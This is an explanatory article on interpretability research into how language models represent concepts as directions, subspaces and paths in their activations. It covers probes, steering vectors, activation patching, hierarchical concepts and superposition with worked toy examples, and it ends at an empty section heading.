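# Concepts as directions, reasoning as subspaces or paths: the geometry of learned representations

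## Directions, subspaces and paths in a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers and alters that list many times. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, so researchers can ask geometric questions about it, such as whether texts about the same thing lie near each other, or whether a given change of meaning always moves the point the same way. The best-known claim in this field is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. Other proposals are that some concepts correspond to curved shapes, that each part of a situation has its own subspace, or that reasoning can be described as a path.

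### How a transformer builds its vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token in a table of learned vectors (ordered lists of numbers) called embeddings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers for gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, so its embedding table contains about 579 million numbers.

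Each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b). Every layer adds to it twice, first the output of an attention module and then that of a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update in a form that comes down to this:

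h(after layer) = h(before layer) + attention output + MLP output

After 36 layers, the vector is the original embedding plus 72 additions. An activation is the vector's value at one position and one layer.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel, 64 per layer in gpt-oss-120b. At each position, a head computes a short "query" vector from the residual stream and compares it with "key" vectors from that position and earlier ones. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the same positions, converts the result back to full length and adds it to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second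 matrix. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings the information for "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream encodes little more than the token at that position at the first layer, and by the last layer the prediction can be read directly from it.

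Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that each layer reads from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output back. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in an activation thus have no special meaning, while a direction keeps its meaning when it is rotated with the space. Different attention heads can also use different subspaces, and what a head adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

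Models rescale the residual stream before each module, but Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations, arguing that neighboring matrices can absorb most of it. Not all models still use a single running sum. In its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream into several parallel vectors. Learned weights mix these vectors before each layer and update them after it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly to models with several.

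### The geometry, with four words

In a toy model with two dimensions, the first axis represents royalty and the second represents gender. Four words have made-up positions: king (5, 1), queen (5, −1), man (1, 1) and woman (1, −1).

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For king and queen it is 5×5 + 1×(−1) = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, here √26 for both. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, 24/26 or about 0.92. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, −1 means they point opposite ways, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

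A direction is a line through the origin. The dot product of an activation with a vector of length 1 on that line is the activation's projection, a number that measures how far along the line it lies. King's projection is 5 on the royalty direction and 1 on the gender direction. Since these directions are orthogonal, moving a word along one doesn't change its projection on the other. If they had a cosine of 0.2 instead, each unit of movement along one would change the projection on the other by 0.2. Real models are closer to the second case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that orthogonality is rarely perfect and that directions can drift from layer to layer.

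The difference between two words is also a vector. Queen minus king is (0, −2), and so is woman minus man, so king + (woman − man) equals queen. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the idea's early prominence to approximate regularities like this in older word embeddings.

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen vectors. Its dimension is the smallest number of vectors needed to generate it, so a direction has dimension 1 and a plane through the origin has dimension 2. Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part that lies in the subspace and drops the rest. In a real model, the royalty–gender plane would be a two-dimensional subspace of a 2,880-dimensional space.

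A manifold is a shape that looks flat close up but may curve overall, such as a circle or a helix. Suppose a model placed the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle. The angle alone would identify the day, but no single projection would. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, would have the same projection onto the axis that runs through Monday. The circle is a one-dimensional manifold but needs a plane to lie in, so "linear" and "one-dimensional" are separate properties. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, count a plane that serves as a unit as a linear feature of dimension 2.

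The usual way to plot points from a 2,880-dimensional space on a page is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the points' average and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to those already found. The average of the four words is (3, 0). Their variance is 4 along royalty and 1 along gender, so royalty is the first principal component and accounts for 80 percent of the total variance.

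Cosines and PCA plots are common in the literature, and both depend on choices that are easy to overlook. In the toy model, man and woman have a cosine of 0 and king and queen have a cosine of 0.92, although the same offset separates each pair. Subtracting the average first makes both cosines 0.6. Stretching the gender axis by a factor of three leaves the two offsets equal to each other, but it raises the variance of gender to 9 and makes gender the first principal component. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that none of the common formulations of the linear representation hypothesis requires a rule for measuring angles and lengths, but much of the usual evidence for it does.

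### Reading, steering and patching

Three kinds of experiment recur in this field. One is the linear probe, which tests what information an activation contains. The researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, say masculine and feminine, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label from the activation h. If the prediction also works on new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information, so Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a model forms a representation from the claim that it uses it.

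In steering, a researcher intervenes by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, then checks whether the output changes as expected. A common way to compute the vector is to take the average activation on texts that show some property and subtract the average on texts that lack it. In the toy model, adding (0, −2) to king gives queen.

Yao and colleagues explain why a probe's weights and a steering vector are not two estimates of the same thing, although both are lists of 2,880 numbers. If we again stretch the gender axis by a factor of three, the steering vector from king to queen grows from (0, −2) to (0, −6), but the weight of a probe that reads gender must shrink from 1 to 1/3 to give the same answers. Comparing the two therefore requires an extra assumption about how to measure the space.

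Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with the corresponding values from another input. The version most relevant to geometry replaces only the activation's component in a chosen subspace. For example, patching woman's gender component into king changes (5, 1) to (5, −1), which is queen. Unlike a probe, this patch can provide evidence that later layers use the subspace for gender, if it changes the model's output from what suits a king to what suits a queen and changes nothing else about the output.

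### Two kinds of dependence

Proposals that extend geometry from concepts to reasoning often concern "dependent" reasoning, and the word covers two different situations.

A model may represent several uncertain facts at once, and their values may be correlated. For example, a text may leave open whether it rained last night and whether the street is wet. Each has a probability of one half, but rain with a wet street has probability 0.45, no rain with a dry street 0.45, and the two mixed cases 0.05 each. A factored representation keeps each fact in its own subspace. If those subspaces hold only the separate probabilities, the correlation is lost. A joint representation can keep it by covering every combination, but the number of values needed grows quickly. A full joint distribution over ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 numbers, compared with 10 for the separate probabilities.

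The other situation is a sequence of steps in which a later step needs the result of an earlier one. To work out (3 + 4) × 5 in the order written, a model must get 7 before it can multiply by 5. The order matters here even if nothing is uncertain or correlated, and a transformer's architecture constrains that order. Within one position, a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Attention has a similar limit, because a head cannot fetch a result that an earlier position reaches only at a later layer. The model may then have to compute the result again, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out. It can also write the 7 as a token, which makes it available to every layer at the next position.

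Correlated parts and sequential steps are different kinds of dependence, and evidence about one reveals little about the other. For correlated parts, the question is how many dimensions a single activation needs to represent them, while for sequential steps it is how one activation leads to the next. A detective story would involve both, since a clue can make the probabilities of two suspects' guilt rise and fall together and can also support a chain of deductions.

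### What "path" can mean

A path across layers follows one token position from the embedding to the last layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of the model above, the path has 25 points, one for the embedding and one after each of the 24 layers.

A path across tokens stays at one layer and follows the activation from token to token, or from one written step of an argument to the next. It can be far longer than a path across layers. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. Researchers were drawing such paths before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Jeffrey Elman used PCA to trace the states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

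Elhage and colleagues use "path" differently, to mean a chain of components through which information flows, for example from the embedding through one head in layer 1 and another in layer 2 to the output. In a model with only attention layers, if the attention weights are held fixed, the output is exactly a sum of one term per chain. Two layers of twelve heads give 13 × 13 = 169 terms, because at each layer the information passes through one of the heads or bypasses them all. Such a chain has no shape in activation space, so a finding about it does not support a claim about the curvature or direction of a trajectory.

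### The competing views

The simplest view is that a concept is a single direction and that an activation's projection on it gives the concept's strength. The weak version of this view covers some concepts, while the strong version covers all of them and treats an activation as approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of such directions, are based on the strong version. A second view is that some concepts, such as days of the week, need a curved or multi-dimensional shape. A third is that the model represents structure in subspaces, which keep who did something separate from whom it was done to. Some researchers also describe reasoning as a path, in which the movement from one activation to the next carries information that no single activation does. The proposals about structure and reasoning come from different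 groups with different experiments, and they do not form a single theory.

The views are compatible when stated this loosely. A direction is a one-dimensional subspace, a circle lies in a plane, and every point on a path may be a sum of directions. Finding a direction for royalty therefore does not contradict finding a circle for weekdays.

The direction, subspace and path views begin to conflict once they are stated in detail. One point of conflict is the number of dimensions. If a single number recovers the weekday, and changing that number is enough to change the model's answer, there is no need to describe the weekdays as a circle. Another is whether the representations of a sentence's parts add together. If they do, replacing one person with another in the same role shifts the activation by the same vector whatever else the sentence contains, which need not happen in a joint representation.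 Order matters only in the path view, and describing activations as a path adds nothing if they predict the answer equally well in shuffled order. The hardest detail to establish is which structure the model uses, since a shape can be clear in a PCA plot even when no later layer depends on it. Lee and colleagues recommend specifying the model, the place in it, the feature and the data for every such claim, because a representation can be linear in one layer and not in another.

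## The case that concepts are directions

The case for concept directions begins with approximate word arithmetic, such as woman − man + king ≈ queen, which Tomas Mikolov and two co-authors found in the embeddings of recurrent networks in 2013. Researchers turned such findings into a test with analogy questions like "man is to woman as king is to what?" A program computes woman − man + king and answers with the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

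GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reportedly answered 75 percent of such questions correctly. Lee and colleagues report that it scored below 30 percent on the Big Analogy Test Set (BATS), a larger test that Anna Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. The relations in BATS range from verb endings to countries and their capitals, and some relations may have no offset that works even if others do.

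A correct answer can also mislead, because the usual test excludes the three input words from the possible answers. In the toy model, king is at (5, 1) and queen is at (5, −1). If woman − man were (0, 0.4), which points the opposite way from queen − king, then woman − man + king would be (5, 1.4), and the nearest word would be king. With king excluded, the program would answer queen as long as no other word was closer. The answer would be correct even though the two pairs had no common gender direction. Comparing the offsets directly is a stricter test, which later work on transformers used.

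### Three meanings of "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) pointed out that researchers used "linear representation" in three senses. In the subspace sense, the differences between king and queen, man and woman, and all similar pairs lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. The paper gives conditions under which the three senses agree.

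The argument concerns the model's final step. Let λ be the activation at the last position after the last layer, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of word y. The model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the log-odds of queen against king are

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. A concept has a direction g if the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of g for every pair. The log-odds for any such pair are then a positive number times λ·g, which has the form of a linear probe, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. However, a probe trained on ordinary text may differ from g. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up some gender, but g would not.

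Steering adds a vector s to λ, which changes the log-odds of queen against king by s·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). A good steering vector for gender must therefore have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call concepts that can vary independently of each other causally separable. Gender and English-versus-French are causally separable, because king, queen, roi and reine cover all four combinations, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not.

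The steering vector s and the word direction g need not be equal. Training constrains only the probabilities, so multiplying all the word vectors by any invertible matrix and transforming the activations to compensate gives a model that behaves identically. In the toy model, adding each word's gender coordinate to its royalty coordinate gives king (6, 1), queen (4, −1), man (2, 1) and woman (0, −1). The gender offset, queen minus king, becomes (−2, −2), and the royalty offset, king minus man, is (4, 0). The angle between them goes from 90 to 135 degrees with no change in behavior.

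Park and colleagues' answer is to replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal by definition. To calculate it, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept is uncorrelated with its value on another. The formula they use is

⟨u, v⟩ = u·Cov⁻¹v

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together across the vocabulary. In the skewed toy model, Cov has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and the product of the two offsets comes out as 0 again. The same matrix turns a word direction into a steering vector, s = Cov⁻¹g. Here it turns (−2, −2) into (0, −2). Adding (0, −2) to λ raises the log-odds of queen against king by 4 and leaves those of king against man unchanged. The assumption alone doesn't single out this formula.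 It allows a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing one of them, so they take the simplest.

They tested the account on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023. Of their 27 concepts, 22 came from BATS, four were pairs of languages and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. They left out each word pair in turn, estimated the concept's direction from its other pairs, and measured how closely the left-out pair aligned with that direction. The left-out pairs aligned substantially better than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

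The evidence also supported the other two senses. A French–Spanish direction computed only from translated words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. One steering test used the prompt "Long live the", which the model normally completes with "king". As the researchers added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five. The vector did not change the odds of "King" against "king", so it shifted gender without affecting capitalization.

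### Hierarchies and random concepts

Counterfactual pairs work for concepts that have an opposite, but "animal" has none. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead define an attribute by the set of words that have it. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of mammal words relative to bird words. If it changed those odds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". The animal vector must therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. They also argue that natural categories form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent), with one corner per category. Mammal, bird, reptile and fish would be the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers estimated vectors in Google's Gemma model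 for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and report that the geometry matched WordNet's hierarchy.

But near-orthogonality is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues credit Satvik Golechha and Nandi with observing that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in spaces with so many dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, or roughly 0.02 in 2,880 dimensions. The causal inner product adds to the effect because using it amounts to "whitening" the word vectors, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

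The hierarchy result would hold even for randomly chosen words if whitening made all word vectors exactly orthogonal to one another, each with length 1. Suppose any ten words form a class and any three of those form a subclass. The average vector of the class has a dot product of 1/10 with itself and also 1/10 with the average vector of the subclass. The class average is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two averages, as the theory predicts for animal and mammal. Real models have fewer dimensions than words, so this holds only approximately.

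The objection does not apply to the test with left-out pairs, where random word pairs were the baseline and did clearly worse. It also does not explain the departures from orthogonality, which follow a pattern that random directions would not be expected to produce. In the 27-concept experiment, verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with all four language pairs except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French–Spanish is the exception because the two languages have similar capitalization rules.

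### Why training might produce directions

These definitions state what follows if a model has concept directions, but not why it would have any. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces them to next-token training. It uses a simplified world with a fixed list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The next word settles every concept, so each word stands for exactly one combination of answers.

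One route to directions runs through contexts that leave gender open. Suppose gender is independent of the other concepts, so that the odds of female against male are the same in all such contexts. A model that has learned these odds for every word pair satisfies

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

for each of these contexts. If two differences have the same dot product with every context in a set, they can differ only in directions that those contexts never use. Within the part of the space that the contexts span, the two gender differences must agree. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that identical odds in every context are a lot to ask of real language.

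Their other argument doesn't need that condition and relies on contexts that settle gender. If the context says that the ruler is a woman, the probability of king should be close to zero compared with that of queen. The ratio of the two is exp(−λ·d), where d is γ(queen) − γ(king). It is about 0.007 when λ·d is 5 and 0.00005 when λ·d is 10, but it never reaches zero. Gradient descent, which trains a model through repeated small changes that reduce its error, therefore keeps making d longer. Earlier mathematical work on problems of this type shows that d converges on the direction that separates the female contexts from the male ones by the widest margin. This direction depends on the contexts and not on the word pair, so queen minus king and woman minus man become closer to parallel. If the context vectors are also trained, the difference between female and male contexts lines up with this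 direction too, provided the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long.

The proofs simplify training considerably. They cover one part of the objective, in the limit of infinite training, and they treat each context as a vector that training can adjust freely, whereas a transformer has to compute that vector from the text. Jiang and colleagues support the proofs with simulations in which concept directions emerged even when the dependencies between concepts were random, and they report that results from LLaMA-2 are consistent with some of the theory's predictions. If the account is right, directions are a by-product of the training objective and should appear in architectures other than the transformer.

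### The last layer and the middle layers

The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues both multiply the activation directly by the unembedding vectors, which happens only after the last layer. Lee and colleagues warn against using either result to justify a claim about an earlier layer, where many nonlinear steps still separate the activation from the output.

The theory predicts linear representations in the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment, toxicity and political outlook in which probing or steering worked best there. In a 28-layer model, a 2025 study of six traits, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15. The evidence for directions in the middle layers is therefore only experimental. Several of the nonlinear representations in the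 literature also come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

### Board positions, truth and places

An early experiment used a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read the board state from its residual stream. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent at the fourth layer.

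A piece's color follows from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't combine the two to recover it. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A piece is black exactly when m × t is 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can separate those cases from the rest. A model could therefore represent both ownership and turn as directions, and a linear probe for color would still fail. When a probe fails, the researcher may have tested for the wrong concept. This also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always propose another concept.

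Researchers have also probed for properties of the world outside the text. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) studied sets of true and false statements, and Lee and colleagues cite them among those who found that linear separation was clearest at intermediate layers. A 2025 study reports linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The concern about probes picking up a correlated concept applies here, because true statements are often more familiar than false ones, and familiarity could help a probe tell them apart.

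Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) probed for quantities instead of categories. They predicted the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia, another family of open models. The probes improved with depth until about halfway through the network. Fitting a linear regression to latitude is a stricter test than separating north from south, because equal steps in latitude must also produce roughly equal steps along the direction. Showing that a model uses this information requires an intervention.

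### Changing the language of a reply

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran such an intervention on the language in which a model answers. He tested two models, the larger of which was Qwen 3.5-2B, with 24 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. He collected activations from 20,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs, ran PCA at each layer, and chose the component among the first 150 that best separated the two languages. He then added multiples of that component to the activations while the model answered new prompts.

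Without steering, English prompts produced no Chinese characters. A push at layer 18 of five times the average distance between the two languages raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4 percent, while random vectors of the same length raised it to only 2.7 percent. A push in the opposite direction cut the share from its usual 89 percent to 0.1 percent, while random vectors left it at 86.6 percent. Few experiments compare steering with random directions this directly, and the comparison rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would switch the language. In the other model, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the control was less clean because random vectors also caused some drift between languages in the late layers.

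A push several times larger than the natural difference can take activations well outside their usual range, so Srivastav also tried removing the component from Chinese activations. At Qwen's early and middle layers, the replies stayed 89 percent Chinese. At the last layer, the share fell to 17.6 percent and the model reverted toward English. Adding the direction is therefore enough to switch languages even at layers where removing it has no effect. Perhaps the model carries the same information elsewhere in the activation or computes it again later.

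Steering toward Spanish also changed the content of the response in at least one example. When the prompt was about a diabetes specialist's statement, the unsteered response identified the doctor, while the steered response was a question to the user about the topic of the query. A vector that met Park and colleagues' definition would have changed only the language.

### Countries, species and professions

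*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on hierarchies to the middle layers and to names of more than one token, such as Babe Ruth. Park and colleagues' hierarchy paper studied only the final step of the model, and its definitions apply only to single tokens. The newer paper used five hierarchies, covering locations, people, organizations, living things and research topics, and kept only the facts that a model already answered correctly.

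For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the activation of a child, such as Osaka, to the activation of its parent, Japan, at a later layer. Running the map backward from "Japan" gives a direction in the space of child activations that represents "part of Japan". They estimated the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so success could not come from memorizing the test countries.

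They scored each direction in two ways. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has a higher dot product with the correct parent's direction than with any other parent's. For the intervention score, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France at every layer, added the direction for Germany, and counted a success if Germany became more likely than France. The table gives both scores for two of the five hierarchies.

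| Model | People: accuracy | People: intervention | Living things: accuracy | Living things: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Accuracy is high in all four models, but the intervention scores fall steadily down the table. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identify the parent for four in five living things but change the prediction for only about one in eight. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear. They could also be linear but point in directions that this method doesn't find. The method used to estimate a direction does matter. For people in Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the activations of a parent's children gave vectors that succeeded in 10 percent of interventions,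 compared with about 65 percent for vectors from the linear maps.

Two further results complicate the idea that each concept has one direction. The maps performed best with 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000. A hierarchy thus takes up a sizable subspace, even if each parent within it has its own direction. When the researchers applied maps from one hierarchy to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the interventions mostly stopped working. The directions that influence the output seem to be specific to a subject area, while the information a probe can read is more widely shared.

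### Rare facts and unreliable steering

Directions are also missing for some things that models know well. Earlier work had asked whether a linear map of the form

h(object) = W·h(subject) + b

could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for the matching object. An offset like the one from king to queen is the special case in which W changes nothing and b does all the work, so this is a more permissive notion of linearity. It worked for countries and their capitals. It failed for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned those facts too.

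Jack Merullo and colleagues looked for the difference in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B tend to represent a relation linearly when its subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, and fail to when they rarely do. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't establish whether frequency itself produces the linear form. But it suggests that a survey of famous examples such as capitals will make linear representations look more common than they are.

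Steering vectors for a model's behavior are less dependable than those for gender or language. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each vector was the average difference between the model's activations for answers that show a behavior and for answers that don't. Earlier studies had found that such vectors work on average for many behaviors but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions.

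Braun found that a steering vector is more likely to be reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to produce it point in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behavior are well separated along the resulting line. Both conditions are close to what the linear representation hypothesis predicts for a concept that has a direction. Behaviors that are hard to steer are therefore plausibly the ones that a single direction describes badly, as Braun also concludes.

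He also computed vectors from seven styles of prompt. For the same behavior, these vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it is hard to call any one of them *the* direction of the behavior.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts the prompts on which steering failed into four types. In the most common type, the prompt's activation has a negative projection on the steering direction. This type accounts for 30 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the family of concepts being steered. The paper interprets the negative projection as a sign that the model doesn't represent the concept for those prompts, but a poorly estimated direction could also produce it. Another 10 to 27 percent of failures occurred where the model was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost no consistent effect.

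### Some concepts or all of them

How much these failures matter depends on which version of the hypothesis one holds. In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version, that all concepts are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The evidence for gender, language, board positions and places supports the weak version well. The failure to find directions for parts and chief executives is awkward for the strong version but not decisive, because it doesn't show that the model uses some other shape. Circular representations of weekdays are a more direct counterexample.

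The weak claim has the opposite problem, since we can infer little about one concept from evidence about another. Lee and colleagues point out that even "gender" has meant different things in different studies. Park and colleagues changed "king" into "queen", while researchers at Anthropic studied gender bias in sentences about a nurse. A direction that works in one of these studies may not work in the other. A method that works on one model can also largely fail on another, as in the case of Qwen3 14B.

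Much of the literature nonetheless starts by assuming linearity. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. A substantial fraction of the work they reviewed used the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear method. Steering with a single vector requires only that the weak claim hold for the concept in question, while sparse autoencoders require more than the weak claim.

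## The claim that every activation is a sum of concept directions

Written as an equation, the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that for every text x,

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the activation, a₁ to a_M are the directions of M concepts, and each z is zero or positive and measures how strongly the text involves that concept. In matrix form, this is f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Its activation would be a sum of directions for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory.

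A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which number only a few thousand, so the directions can't all be orthogonal. But any one text involves only a few concepts, so z is sparse, meaning that almost all of its entries are zero. The strong claim depends on this sparsity to make up for the lack of dimensions.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest example has three concepts in a plane, with directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

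a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −0.5. If a text involves only concept 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0, and researchers call such errors interference. An MLP can remove these errors by setting negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

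If a text involves concepts 1 and 2, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the same correction, both concepts appear at half their true strength. If the text involves all three, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text that involves none of them.

Suppose each concept is present independently with probability p. With three directions in the plane, the readings are wrong when two or more concepts are present, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. Giving two concepts orthogonal directions and leaving the third out fails whenever the third is present, which has probability p. When p is 0.5, both schemes fail on half of all texts. When p is 0.01, three directions in the plane fail on about 3 texts in 10,000, while the orthogonal scheme fails on 100.

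Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, which causes some interference between the concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that training can produce it. In one experiment, a small network had to compress five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were often present, the network gave orthogonal directions to the two most important and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When they were rare, it stored more than two. The directions in networks like this tended to form regular shapes, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

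Interference also affects a model's weights. If two unrelated concepts have overlapping directions, a weight used for one also has some effect on the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central problem in explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it handled one example.

### How many concepts fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a model needs to store m concepts if a text involves at most k of them. The answer depends on how later layers extract the concepts. If they can use any method, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. This follows from results of the 2000s on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements. If a linear probe has to read each concept to within a fixed error, k² log m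 dimensions are enough and (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, up to constant factors.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If no two directions have a dot product above ε/k, then k concepts cannot cause more than ε of interference. Random directions meet this condition with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches about 4k² ln(m)/ε². For a million concepts, ten per text and an error below 0.5, that is about 22,000 dimensions. This figure doubles if the number of concepts rises to a trillion, and quadruples if each text contains twenty concepts instead of ten.

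The activations of gpt-oss-120b have only 2,880 dimensions, but the formula covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Random interference mostly cancels, so with ten concepts per text, the typical error in 2,880 dimensions would be about 0.06.

The lower limit applies to every possible choice of directions, not just random ones. With too few dimensions, at least one probe must pick up interference from many other concepts at once. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to each probe does not significantly raise the capacity. Garg and colleagues note that a following layer with a few thousand neurons can't read every stored concept separately, because it can take only a few thousand linear readings.

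The same paper gives another reason why the direction that reads a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 has activation (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) reads cat as 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe (0, 1) reads happy as 3. Both readings are exact because each probe is orthogonal to the other concept's storage direction.

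Garg and colleagues give an extreme construction in which all the storage directions nearly coincide, and so do all the probes, yet every concept remains readable. Each probe is also almost orthogonal to its own concept's storage direction. A high cosine between two storage directions therefore does not show that a model confuses the concepts. The construction needs long vectors, because if every vector has a length close to 1, each concept's probe and storage direction must nearly agree, and the directions of different concepts must be nearly orthogonal.

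### Learning the directions from activations

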